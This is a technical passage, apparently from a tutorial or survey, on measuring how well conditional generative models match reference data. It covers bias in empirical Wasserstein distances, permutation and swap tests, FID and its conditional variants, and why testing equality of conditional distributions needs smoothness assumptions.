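It is tempting to subtract the baseline from the score. Papp and Sherlock's centred estimators do this for W2 and its square. With P_n and P_n′ again two independent sets of references and Q_n a set of outputs, the estimators are

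$$U=W_2^2(Q_n,P_n)-W_2^2(P_n',P_n),\qquad L=W_2(Q_n,P_n)-W_2(P_n',P_n)$$

Both average zero for a perfect generator. The absolute value of L's average never exceeds the true W2. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of L is at most W2(Q_n, P_n′). If each output is paired with a reference through the optimal coupling of the true distributions, this distance is on average at most the true W2. The pairing does not change the average of either term in L, so the bound on L's average also holds for independent samples.

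The average of U is an upper bound on the true squared W2 only if the optimal transport from outputs to references never moves two points farther apart, so the outputs must be more spread out than the references in a strong sense. The bound is exact when the generator's only fault is a constant shift. Hung objects that these conditions are hard to justify for survey data, which are often discrete and polarized. The conditions also fail when a generator's outputs have too little variety, which is a common fault.

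Another option is to subtract half of the floor for each distribution, as the Sinkhorn divergence does with its self-costs:

$$W_2^2(P_n,Q_n)-\tfrac12W_2^2(P_n,P_n')-\tfrac12W_2^2(Q_n,Q_n')$$

The table applies both corrections to the 1,000-dimensional example.

| Spread, s | True squared W2 | Average U | Half of each floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −850 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 250 | −675 | 19 |
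| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 1,175 | 19 |

U is a valid upper bound for the generator with too much spread, but it is nearly five times the true value. For generators with too little spread, U is negative, which is a useful warning if it isn't rounded up to zero. Subtracting half of each floor puts these four generators in the right order, but the resulting values are only 7.5% of the true ones. A single estimate can also be negative by chance.

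The energy distance also subtracts distances within each set, but it replaces the best matching with an average over all pairs:

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-x'\|-\mathbb{E}\|x_1-x_2\|-\mathbb{E}\|x_1'-x_2'\|$$

Here x, x₁ and x₂ are independent references and x′, x₁′ and x₂′ are independent outputs. An average over pairs has no upward bias, provided that the tester never pairs a sample with itself. In the example, the expected energy distance is 0 for the perfect generator and about 18.5 for the one that outputs zeros. In one dimension it is twice the Cramér distance, which Bellemare and colleagues recommend for training. For the late trains, that distance is (θ̂ − θ)², and its average is

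$$(\theta^*-\theta)^2+\frac{\theta^*(1-\theta^*)}{m}$$

where θ* is the true probability. The noise term is the same for every generator, so the correct θ always has the lowest average score. The price is that the result is no longer the cost of moving one distribution onto the other.

### Plotting the score against the number of samples

A tester can also compute the score for 100, 200, 400 and more samples and look at the trend. If the curve flattens well above zero while the reference baseline keeps falling, the remaining distance is probably real. Manole and Niles-Weed found that the distance between well-separated distributions is easier to estimate, so the curve for a bad generator tends to flatten early.

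In high dimension, however, a score can fall so slowly as the sample grows that it appears constant. In the example, the perfect generator's score drops from 1,850 with 100 samples to about 1,760 with 10,000, while the zero generator's score stays at 1,000. A tester could easily conclude that both scores have settled and that the zero generator is better. Extrapolating the curves can't replace collecting more data. For a 20-dimensional normal distribution, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated a line fitted to samples of up to 10,000 and estimated that reducing the W1 floor to 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples.

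### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether the observed distance is larger than chance would produce if the references and outputs came from the same distribution. Hung proposes the following procedure for W1, and it works the same way for W2:

1. Compute the distance between the n references and m outputs.
2. Pool all n + m samples and shuffle the labels that mark them as references or outputs.
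3. Split the pool by the shuffled labels into sets of n and m, and compute their distance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.

The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled distances at least as large as the observed one}}{B+1}$$

If the two distributions are equal, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so p falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds at any sample size and in any dimension.

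The test also rejects the zero generator, even though it has a better raw score than the perfect one. After shuffling, each set contains about 50 reference vectors and 50 lists of zeros. Matching vectors with zeros still gives 1,000 on average, but matching vectors with vectors and zeros with zeros lowers the distance to about 935. No shuffled distance can exceed the observed one, and with 500 shuffles the p-value is about 0.002. The shuffled baseline differs from the reference baseline of 1,850 because half of the pool comes from the generator.

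The power of the test varied widely in Hung's simulations. With 500 shuffles per test and a 5% threshold, the test wrongly found a difference between equal distributions in 4.4% to 5.1% of runs. For points spread uniformly over a unit square, it detected a shift of 0.1 in both coordinates in 83% of runs, but a shift of 0.05 in only 25%. Another simulation used 1,000 survey choices per group among 729 possible profiles (six attributes with three levels each). The test detected a difference in 53% of runs when one group's preferences differed slightly on all six attributes, but in only 11% when they differed by the same amount on just one.

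A bad generator can therefore get a large p-value. If there are far more possible outputs than samples, the observed and shuffled distances can both be near their maximum, so the test has almost no power. With enough data, the test will reject nearly every imperfect generator, so a small p-value can result from a minor fault. Hung also suggests reporting how far the observed distance exceeds the average shuffled one, as a description rather than an estimate of the true distance.

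For a per-condition distance, the tester should shuffle labels only within each condition and recompute the average over conditions after each shuffle. This gives one p-value for the whole generator. Separate tests on 100 conditions at the 5% level would reject a perfect generator about five times. If one person supplied several records, their labels should move together, because the records are not independent. With a single reference and a single output per condition, the test cannot work, because swapping the two leaves their distance unchanged.

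### What uncertainty intervals cover

The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval on a score. It repeatedly draws new samples with replacement from the existing ones and recomputes the distance. Hung shows that this does not remove the upward bias. The resampled sets retain the chance differences between the original sets, so the interval is built around a score that is already too high. In simulations with identical distributions, the bootstrap distances stayed above zero, and they were further from zero in three dimensions than in one.

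The standard bootstrap correction doubles the observed distance and subtracts the average bootstrap distance. It assumes that resampling adds the same bias as the original sampling did. This assumption can fail badly when the distance is near zero, and the corrected distance can be negative.

An interval can still show how much a score would change with new samples. In the 1,000-dimensional example, about 95% of the perfect generator's scores fall within 13 of 1,850. But a narrow interval around the difference between two generators' scores doesn't mean that the one with the better score is the better generator. In this example, the perfect generator would score about 850 worse than the other in almost every repetition. Intervals are more useful for corrected scores, where they show whether a small or negative value could be noise.

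### Reading a single score

A score of 1,900 in 1,000 dimensions with 100 samples per condition means little without the scores of known generators on the same references.

The example extends to many conditions if each condition has its own mean, with a typical squared length of 100, and keeps the standard normal spread around it. The reference baseline is still 1,850. One deliberately bad generator outputs each condition's mean, estimated from separate data. Another ignores the condition, which the tester can imitate by taking real outputs from randomly chosen conditions. The generator in the last row below also ignores the condition, and it shrinks its outputs by 10% towards the overall mean.

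| Generator | True squared W2, averaged over conditions | Raw score | Half of each floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1,850 | 0 |
| Always outputs the condition's mean | 1,000 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Ignores the condition | 102 | 2,040 | 100 |
| Ignores the condition, outputs shrunk by 10% | 103 | 1,850 | 100 |

The model's score of 1,900 is 50 above the floor, and a generator that ignores the condition would score only 190 above it. If the model's outputs have the right spread, it has missed about a quarter of the possible gain from using the condition, even though its raw score is only 3% above the perfect generator's.

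The generator in the last row ignores its input completely, but its raw score still matches the floor because its reduced spread lowers the score by as much as its wrong means raise it. The corrected score detects this failure, but it also ranks the generator that outputs only means ahead of those that ignore the condition, even though the means-only generator's true distance is about ten times theirs. A tester should therefore compare the spread of the outputs with that of the references in each condition before using either score to rank generators.

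## What do Fréchet distances on learned features measure?

Even a small colour photograph has thousands of pixel values, and in that many dimensions the noise floor of an empirical Wasserstein distance barely falls as samples accumulate. People who test image generators therefore usually compare summaries of the images. They pass each image through a trained network that turns it into a list of features, fit one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, and use a formula for the W2 distance between the two Gaussians, which is called a Fréchet distance. The most common version is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs.

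### What the Gaussian fit keeps and discards

Let μ_P and Σ_P be the mean and covariance matrix of the reference features, and μ_Q and Σ_Q those of the generated features. FID is the squared W2 between the fitted Gaussians:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)², where σ is the standard deviation.

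The Fréchet distance is also a lower bound on the squared W2 between features that are not Gaussian. Under any coupling, the average squared distance is ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2C), where C is the covariance between the paired features. The trace of C is at most the trace of the matrix root in the Fréchet formula, so the average squared distance is at least the Fréchet distance. For two Gaussians, the best coupling reaches this bound.

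The Fréchet distance can be much smaller than the squared W2. The pooled train delays have mean 9 and variance 31. A generator that always predicts the class average outputs 4 or 14 minutes, also with mean 9 but with variance 25. The Fréchet distance is (√31 − 5)², or about 0.32, while the squared W2 is 6. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example that works in any number of dimensions. A standard normal distribution and a uniform distribution on a cube, with each coordinate between −√3 and √3, have the same mean and covariance, so their Fréchet distance is 0. Their squared W2 is about 0.046 per coordinate, or about 93 for 2,048 coordinates.

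*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) exploits this weakness with actual images. Chen adjusted 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception features nearly matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The adjusted images still look like noise, but their FID is 24.7, while 512 other real photographs score 58.6. The real photographs score worse because their mean and covariance differ from the reference set's by chance, and the optimization removed most of that difference for the noise images.

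An ordinary generator would not produce such images by accident, but developers tune their models to lower FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a case in which the setting with the lowest FID scored worst on a separate measure of image quality.

### The finite-sample bias of FID

The Gaussian fit greatly reduces the sampling problem. For a perfect generator with d independent standard normal features, the Fréchet distance between two sets of n samples averages about d²/(2n) when d is large and n is well above d. Each covariance matrix has about d²/2 distinct entries, and the squared error in each entry is of order 1/n. Doubling the number of samples therefore halves the average distance in any dimension.

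In the 1,000-dimensional example, the empirical squared W2 of a perfect generator is still about 1,760 with 10,000 samples, while its Fréchet distance is about 50. The generator that outputs only zeros scores about 1,000 on both measures, so only the Fréchet distance ranks the perfect generator as better.

The Fréchet distance can still rank a generator with slightly too little spread above a correct one. If the generator multiplies the spread of its outputs by s, its Fréchet distance with 10,000 samples is about 1,000(1 − s)² + 50s, which is lowest at s = 0.975. A developer who tuned s to minimize this distance would end up with 2.5% too little spread. Tuning s on the empirical W2 with the same number of samples would leave the outputs with only about 12% of the correct spread.

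Chen's measurements on real CIFAR photographs show the same 1/n rate. Two sets of 2,000 photographs have a FID of about 24.3, and two sets of 25,000 have a FID of 1.99, so using 12.5 times as many samples reduces the FID by a factor of about 12. According to *MIND* (2026), image papers typically use 10,000 or 50,000 samples because FID requires estimating such a large covariance matrix.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the bias also depends on the generator. With a fixed set of references and N generated images, the average score is

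$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N]=\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\right)$$

where K differs between generators. They trained two GANs with identical architectures, and which one had the lower FID depended on N. Using the same N for both does not solve this, because K/N still differs. As Chong and Forsyth report, *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) had already ruled out an estimator of FID that is unbiased for every distribution.

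They therefore compute FID at 15 sample sizes from a pool of 50,000 generated images, fit a straight line against 1/N and extrapolate to 1/N = 0. The fits are good because the bias of FID is close to K/N. The same extrapolation would fail for an empirical Wasserstein distance in high dimension. It removes only the bias due to the finite number of generated images, so any error from a small reference set remains.

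### How researchers regard FID in 2025 and 2026

*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) describes FID as the most popular metric for image generators, even though researchers have repeatedly questioned it. A network trained for recognition learns to assign the same label to a sharp photo of a cat and a slightly blurred one, so its features may carry little information about defects that people notice at once. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the features of real and generated images often have skewed distributions with several peaks, so the Gaussian fit is inaccurate. Inception-v3 was also trained on ImageNet, so its features may be unsuitable for evaluating faces or medical scans.

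Small differences between reported scores can also come from random variation in training. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image model 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The scores ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation between trained copies was 0.44, about 3.2 times the standard deviation between sets of images from one copy. They advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive and reporting several training runs. The variation between copies matters for claims that one training method is better than another. To compare two particular trained models, a tester only needs to account for the variation between sets of images and correct for bias.

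Several scores now appear beside FID or aim to replace it:

| Score | What it computes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FID∞ | FID extrapolated to unlimited generated images | Still only means and covariances |
| FD-DINOv2 | Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels | Still only means and covariances |
| KID | Kernel distance (MMD) on Inception features with a cubic polynomial kernel | Zero whenever all moments up to the third agree |
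| CMMD | MMD with a Gaussian kernel on features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions | Depends on the kernel width |
| MIND | Sliced Wasserstein distance on features | Weak response to errors that few directions show |
| Precision and recall | Realism and coverage as separate numbers | No single ranking |

*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* finds that the relation between a score and image quality depends on the reference dataset, even after changing the network to DINOv2 or the distance to KID. Chen proposes a permutation test that combines several kernel and graph statistics and also indicates whether the outputs vary too little or too much. FID cannot distinguish these two cases because it stays the same when the references and outputs are swapped.

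### A separate FID for each class

All of these scores are usually computed on samples pooled across conditions, so a generator can score well while ignoring its condition. If the conditions are class labels, a simple remedy is to compute an FID for each class and average them. Takeru Miyato and Masanori Koyama did this in 2018 and called it intra-FID.

Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation*, call this average the within-class FID and add a between-class FID, which compares only the class means. It treats the mean feature vector of each class as one data point, and computes the Fréchet distance between the real class means and the generated ones. They prove that

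$$\mathrm{FID}\le\text{between-class FID}+\text{within-class FID}$$

so a low FID can conceal errors in either component. The within-class FID is in fact an upper bound by itself. Replace each class by its fitted Gaussian. The pooled means and covariances do not change, so FID is at most the squared W2 between the two mixtures of Gaussians. Like any pooled distance, this is at most the per-condition distance, which here is the within-class FID.

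Adding the between-class score therefore counts some errors in the class means twice. The between-class score also can't detect when a generator swaps two equally common classes, because the set of class means is unchanged and the between-class FID is 0. For the swapped trains, the within-class score is 100.

Benny and colleagues compared several GANs on CIFAR-10. Accuracy here is the share of images that a separate classifier assigns to the requested class:

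| Images | FID | Within-class | Between-class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Conditional GAN | 4.31 | 7.14 | 6.30 | 70% |
| InfoGAN | 5.17 | 14.59 | 10.13 | 66% |
| Modified SGAN | 4.46 | 17.07 | 12.34 | 11% |

The modified SGAN's accuracy of 11% is close to chance for ten classes, so the model practically ignored the label. Its FID is still only slightly worse than the conditional GAN's and better than InfoGAN's, but it ranks last on both the within-class and between-class scores.

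Computing FID class by class raises the noise floor. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and a covariance matrix fitted to 50 points in 2,048 dimensions has rank at most 49. Benny and colleagues found the resulting scores very unstable, so they averaged the score over 100 random draws of 50 features. They also divided by the number of features, which is why their values are much lower than other published FIDs. Even so, real ImageNet training photographs have a within-class FID of 4.15 against the validation photographs, compared with a pooled FID of 0.11.

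### The Fréchet Joint Distance

Class-wise scores are not possible when the condition is a caption, a sketch or an outline. For such conditions, *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (DeVries, Romero and colleagues, 2019) joins the features of each image to the features of its condition, multiplied by a number α, and computes one Fréchet distance on the combined vectors. This Fréchet Joint Distance is the Gaussian version of the joint distance, with α² as the condition weight, and it equals FID when α = 0. DeVries and colleagues recommend setting α on the real data so that the scaled condition features have the same average length as the image features.

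They tested the joint score on 10,000 synthetic images of simple shapes. For 30% of the images, they swapped conditions between pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as horizontal position. This left the set of images unchanged, so FID stayed constant. When the condition was a bounding box, the joint score rose in proportion to the distance between the two positions. When the condition was only the type of shape, the joint score did not change either, which is correct because the paired images had the same shape.

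On real models, the joint score added little to FID. Three ImageNet generators ranked in the same order on both, with FIDs of 39.8, 27.4 and 9.55 and joint scores of 63.7, 41.7 and 17.0. DeVries and colleagues explain that most of the models they compared used their conditions in similar ways and differed mainly in image quality.

### The conditional FID

Soloveitchik and colleagues average the Fréchet distance over conditions without dividing the data into classes. They assume that the features of the condition and the output are jointly Gaussian, for the references and for the generator. The mean output is then a linear function of c, and the covariance around that mean is the same for every c. Let Σ_cc be the covariance of the condition features, and let Σ_xc and Σ_x′c be the covariances of the references and of the generated outputs with the condition. The spread that remains in the references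 after a linear regression on c is

$$R_P=\Sigma_P-\Sigma_{xc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{xc}^{\top}$$

and R_Q is the same quantity for the generator. The conditional FID is the sum of three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{CFID}=\;&\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2\\&+\mathrm{Tr}\left[(\Sigma_{xc}-\Sigma_{x'c})\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(\Sigma_{xc}-\Sigma_{x'c})^{\top}\right]\\&+\mathrm{Tr}\left(R_P+R_Q-2\big(R_P^{1/2}R_QR_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)\end{aligned}$$

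The first term is the squared difference between the overall means, as in FID. The second measures how differently the two means change with the condition c. With one condition and one output, it is the squared difference between the two regression slopes, times the variance of c. The third is the Fréchet distance between the remaining spreads.

For the trains, with the weekend coded 0 and the weekday 1, the references have a slope of 10 minutes and a remaining variance of 6:

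| Generator | Overall mean | Response to c | Remaining spread | Conditional FID | True per-condition squared W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the class average | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ignores the class | 0 | 25 | 9.7 | 34.7 | 36 |
| Swaps the classes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

### The image translators

Soloveitchik and colleagues tested the score on image translators, which turn one kind of picture into another. The models are outdated, but the experiments show two different failures. In a rotation task on CelebA faces, they compared pix2pix, trained on matched pairs of inputs and outputs, with MUNIT, trained on unmatched collections. MUNIT's faces were slightly more realistic but unrelated to the inputs. In the second task, Augmented CycleGAN turned outlines of shoes into photographs. One version used the same random input every time and produced only black and red shoes.

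| Task | Model | FID | Joint | Conditional FID | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | pix2pix | 41.23 | 48.55 | 62.39 | 171 |
| Faces | MUNIT | 37.02 | 58.23 | 91.82 | 240 |
| Shoes | 10% matched pairs, varied | 9.90 | 13.80 | 26.57 | 167 |
| Shoes | 10% matched pairs, fixed | 31.56 | 35.88 | 45.81 | 153 |
| Shoes | 80% matched pairs, varied | 9.91 | 13.76 | 26.11 | 164 |

The joint column gives the joint Fréchet distance when both sides share the same conditions, and the errors are computed between image features. On the faces, MUNIT has the better FID, but pix2pix has a much better conditional FID. On the shoes, the model with fixed colours has the lowest mean squared error, but the conditional FID correctly ranks it last. FID and the mean squared error each fail on one task, while the conditional and joint scores identify the faulty model on both.

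These cases are unusual. When Soloveitchik and colleagues compared many models trained on matched pairs, FID and the conditional FID typically behaved alike. As in the comparisons by DeVries and colleagues, the models had all learned to use their input and differed mainly in image quality.

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, apply the same formula to images generated from captions, with DINOv2 features for the images and features from a text encoder for the captions. They checked how often each score ranked two models in the same order as human voters did. For nine recent models on captions from COCO, a photograph dataset, the conditional score agreed with the voters on 24 of 36 pairs and FID agreed on 15. ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences, agreed on 29. On another set of prompts, FID and the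 conditional score ranked four models in the same order. Votes measure which images people like, so this is only indirect evidence about conditional distributions. The COCO comparison used 1,000 captions, fewer than the number of features per image, so sampling noise probably accounts for a large part of each score.

### When the Gaussian assumptions fail

The conditional FID can be zero even when the conditional distributions differ. Suppose the condition c is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the true output is normal with mean 0 and variance c², which is 1 or 9. Suppose also that a generator ignores c and always produces outputs with mean 0 and variance 5. The first two terms vanish because both means are 0 for every c. The third term vanishes because the average variance is 5 on both sides, so the conditional FID is 0.

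The squared W2 between two normal distributions with the same mean is the squared difference between their standard deviations. Averaged over the two conditions, it is

$$\tfrac12(1-\sqrt5)^2+\tfrac12(3-\sqrt5)^2\approx1.06$$

The Fréchet Joint Distance is also 0 here, because the pairs (c, x) have the same means and covariances in both cases. More samples or a different α would not change this. Computing a Fréchet distance for each condition gives the correct 1.06, because the variance is then fitted separately for each condition.

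This failure matters wherever uncertainty depends on the condition. For example, some states of the atmosphere are much harder to forecast than others, and a weather model that generates the same spread for all of them could still get a good conditional FID. Soloveitchik and colleagues acknowledge that their covariances do not depend on the condition, and leave a more flexible version to future work.

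The linear mean can cause a similar failure. Let c be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the true output be exactly c². A generator ignores c and outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The true and generated outputs are both uncorrelated with c and have the same overall mean and variance, so the conditional FID is again 0, although the true average squared W2 is 4/9. A one-hot code for c solves the problem here, because the regression can then fit each class mean exactly, and the conditional FID becomes 4/9.

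For captions and images, a rich set of condition features serves the same purpose, but each added feature makes the regression noisier. With q condition features and n test pairs, chance adds about 2q/n times the remaining variance to the second term, even for a perfect generator. For 2,048 features and 10,000 pairs, that is 41% of the remaining variance. Soloveitchik and colleagues found that the conditional and joint scores both need more samples than FID. In one experiment, they shrank the input images to 32 × 32 pixels to keep the number of samples reasonable.

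In the extreme case where there are as many condition features as test pairs, the regression fits every output exactly and leaves no remaining spread, so the third term is zero. The first two terms add up to the average squared distance between each reference and the output generated for the same condition. The conditional FID then equals the mean squared error, which favours a generator that always outputs the conditional mean.

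## What can be measured when each condition has one reference output?

Continuous conditions, such as the state of the atmosphere before a forecast, rarely recur exactly. A dataset typically has one sample or none for each value, as Tabak, Trigila and Zhao observe in *Data Driven Conditional Optimal Transport* (2019). Computing the distance for a given condition then means comparing the generator's outputs with at most one reference.

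### The only matching allowed

With one reference and one output per condition, a coupling that only pairs samples with the same condition must match each output to its single reference, which is the problem Lin and colleagues describe. Chemseddine and colleagues give an example in which the condition c, the reference x and the output x′ are independent standard normal numbers. Neither x nor x′ depends on c, and both have the same distribution, so the generator is perfect and its true distance for each condition is zero. But the estimated squared distance is the average of (x − x′)², which converges to 2.

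This coupling is optimal at every sample size because it is the only one possible. As the number of conditions n grows, it converges to a coupling that pairs independent draws. When the two distributions are equal, that limit is far from optimal, because the best coupling moves no mass.

For any generator, the estimate is the mean squared error, which adds the generator's variance to that of the references. A generator that always outputs the conditional mean therefore gets the best possible score. In the example, it always outputs 0 and scores 1, while the perfect generator scores 2. W1 has the same fault, with scores of about 0.80 for the constant generator and about 1.13 for the perfect one. When the output is a single number, always outputting the conditional median gives the best W1 score.

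Drawing more outputs from the generator does not help. With a thousand outputs and one reference, the only coupling matches every output to that reference, so the average squared distance has the same expected value as with a single output.

### Borrowing references from nearby conditions

References at other conditions carry information about P(x|c) only if the distribution changes gradually with c. Tabak and colleagues therefore assume smooth conditional densities. They warn that using functions too localized in c again leaves a separate transport problem for each condition, with too few samples to solve it.

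One way to use this assumption is to return to the joint distance, which allows mass to move between conditions with a penalty weighted by β. Chemseddine and colleagues prove that the optimal couplings of the samples can converge to an optimal coupling for the per-condition distance as β grows, provided that the number of samples n also grows fast enough. They do not specify how fast, but a rough calculation gives an estimate. With q condition variables between 0 and 1, the nearest other condition is about n^(−1/q) away, so moving mass there adds a penalty of about βn^(−2/q). If this penalty exceeds the reduction in output distance from a better match, the coupling pairs each reference with the output generated for the same condition.

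For outputs with variance 1 and 10,000 references, β must therefore stay well below 10^8 with one condition variable and 10^4 with two. With ten variables, the limit is about 6. At that weight, the penalty for moving mass a third of the way across one variable's range is less than 0.7, so the joint distance only partly reflects the error when outputs belong to rather different conditions.

A tester can instead divide the conditions into cells, as Lin and colleagues do, and compute a distance within each cell. Suppose that changing the condition by h changes each conditional distribution by at most Lh in W1. If the references and outputs share their conditions, cells of width h understate the true per-condition distance by at most 2Lh, apart from sampling error. They never overstate it, because pooling conditions within a cell cannot increase the distance. For example, if delays change by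 at most 0.1 minutes per degree of temperature, cells five degrees wide understate the distance by at most one minute.

Narrower cells hide less error but contain fewer references, which raises the noise floor. For a one-dimensional output, balancing the two gives a cell width of about n^(−1/(q+2)), ignoring constants, where n is the number of references and q is the number of condition variables. With 10,000 references, the width is 0.05 for one condition variable and 0.46 for ten, so with ten variables each cell spans nearly half the range of every variable.

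Grouping references by nearest neighbours avoids fixed cell boundaries. For each condition c, the tester collects the references at the k closest conditions and compares them with k generated outputs. The generator should produce one output at each of those conditions. If it produces all k at c, even a perfect generator gets a positive distance, because the references come from slightly different distributions.

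### The adapted Wasserstein distance

The adapted Wasserstein distance comes from the study of random processes, where a coupling should not use information from the future. Here the condition comes first and the output second. An ordinary coupling of the pairs may look at x before deciding which c′ to match with c. An adapted coupling must match conditions first and then couple the outputs:

$$\mathrm{AW}_1=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\|c-c'\|+W_1\big(P(x|c),\,Q(x|c')\big)\right]$$

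where π couples the references' conditions with the generator's. The adapted distance is never below the joint W1, with the same cost for changing condition, and never above the per-condition W1.

The adapted distance can be much larger than the joint distance when the output depends on c at a very fine scale. Let c be uniform between 0 and 1. The reference is 1 if the thirtieth decimal of c is even and −1 if it is odd, while the generator outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing c by about 10^(−30) turns one set of pairs into the other, so the joint distance is practically zero. But the generator's distribution at any condition is at distance 1 from either reference value, so the adapted distance is 1 whichever conditions are matched. The adapted distance does not solve the label swap, where it equals 1, like the joint distance, because a coupling can still move all the mass at one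 condition to the other.

Computing this distance directly from the raw samples gives a wrong estimate. If no condition repeats, each sampled conditional distribution is a single point, and the formula above reduces to the joint distance between the two sets of pairs. In the coin example, the estimate converges to nearly zero instead of 1.

Estimators fix this by smoothing the samples. Some round c to a grid, so that many references share a condition. Others add a little random noise to every sample. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the estimated conditional distribution at c becomes a weighted average over all the references, where a reference at c_i has weight proportional to exp(−‖c − c_i‖²/2σ²). As n grows, σ must shrink, but slowly enough that many references still contribute at each c. How quickly the estimate converges depends on how smoothly P(x|c) varies with c. If P(x|c)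 depended on the thirtieth decimal of c, no practical amount of data would be enough to detect it.

### Kernel penalties

A neural network can also do the smoothing. *Consistent Optimal Transport with Empirical Conditional Measures* (Manupriya, Das et al., 2024) trains one to represent the coupling as a function of c. The training loss is the average transport cost plus two penalties that push the coupling's marginals towards P(x|c) and Q(x|c).

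The penalties use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance between distributions. Let π be the network's estimate of P(x|c), and let δ_x be the distribution that puts all its mass on the one recorded reference. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{MMD}^2(\pi,\delta_x)\right]=\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(\pi,P(x|c)\big)+v(c)$$

where v(c) does not depend on π. Comparing π with single references therefore adds a constant to the penalty but does not change which π is best. The squared W2 to a single reference lacks this property, because the amount it adds grows with the variance of π.

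Manupriya and colleagues bound the error in the whole training objective, including its penalties, by order m^(−1/4) for suitable kernels and networks, using m samples from each side and a penalty weight that grows like m^(1/4). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many samples. The bound does not give the error of the Wasserstein distance alone, but that distance does converge as m grows if the network can represent the true conditional distributions.

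The tester now makes the smoothness assumption by choosing the network. If the references and outputs share their conditions, a network flexible enough to reproduce every recorded value exactly would satisfy both penalties by pairing each reference with its own output, as in the example of Chemseddine and colleagues. They also have to train this second network, and errors in its training can look like errors in the generator.

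### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Even a cleverer test would need some assumption, such as smoothness. Suppose a tester has two independent samples of condition-output pairs, and the distribution of conditions may differ between them. A valid test at the 5% level rejects equal conditional distributions at most 5% of the time when they are equal. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that a test that is valid for all continuous distributions of the pairs also rejects at most 5% of the time when the conditional distributions differ, so it is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. This holds for every alternative, every sample size and any level in place of 5%, even if all the data are bounded.

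The theorem builds on work by Shah and Peters (2019), who proved the corresponding result for conditional independence in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* and noted that it covers the equality of two conditional distributions. Lee and colleagues extend the proof to samples whose sizes are fixed in advance.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) explains the difficulty with a dependence hidden in the thirtieth decimal of the condition. The same idea works for two samples. Suppose one sample comes from P(x|c) and another from Q(x|c), where P and Q differ. Two other populations could share a single rule that draws the output from P(x|c) if the thirtieth decimal of c is even and from Q(x|c) if it is odd. That decimal is even for nearly all conditions in one population and odd for nearly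 all in the other.

These two populations have equal conditional distributions, but their data look almost exactly like the original samples. A test that usually rejects the original pair will usually reject this pair too, so the test is invalid. The same construction works against any given test, even one that checks the thirtieth decimal, because it can use a later decimal.

Assuming that P(x|c) changes smoothly with c rules out such constructions. Other assumptions can work too. One of Lee and colleagues' proposed methods relies on an accurate estimate of the ratio between the two densities of conditions. Shah and Peters point out that the theorem needs a continuous condition. If c takes only two values, a tester can run an ordinary two-sample test at each value.

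### Running the generator at the recorded conditions

A tester who can run the generator should run it on the conditions in the reference data. The construction with the hidden decimal then fails, because both outputs in a pair have the same c, down to the last digit. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* that, with shared conditions, the conditional distributions are equal exactly when the joint distributions of (c, x) are equal. The tester can therefore compare the two joint distributions, for which valid tests exist.

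One such test swaps outputs and references within pairs:

1. For each recorded condition c_i with reference x_i, draw one output x_i′ from the generator.
2. Compute a statistic that compares all the pairs (c_i, x_i) with all the pairs (c_i, x_i′).
3. For each i, toss a coin and swap x_i with x_i′ if it lands heads. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and calculate the p-value as in any permutation test.

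If Q(x|c) = P(x|c), then x_i and x_i′ are two independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the distribution of the data. The test is therefore exactly valid at any sample size and requires no smoothness assumption. Suppose the statistic is the absolute value of the summed differences, and the generated delay is longer than the recorded one on each of ten days with different temperatures. Only 2 of the 1,024 possible swap patterns give a statistic as large as the observed one, so p is about 0.002.

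The references must not come from the training data, and the recorded pairs must be independent of each other. Pairs from consecutive weather forecasts can be dependent, because one day's outcome is part of the next day's condition.

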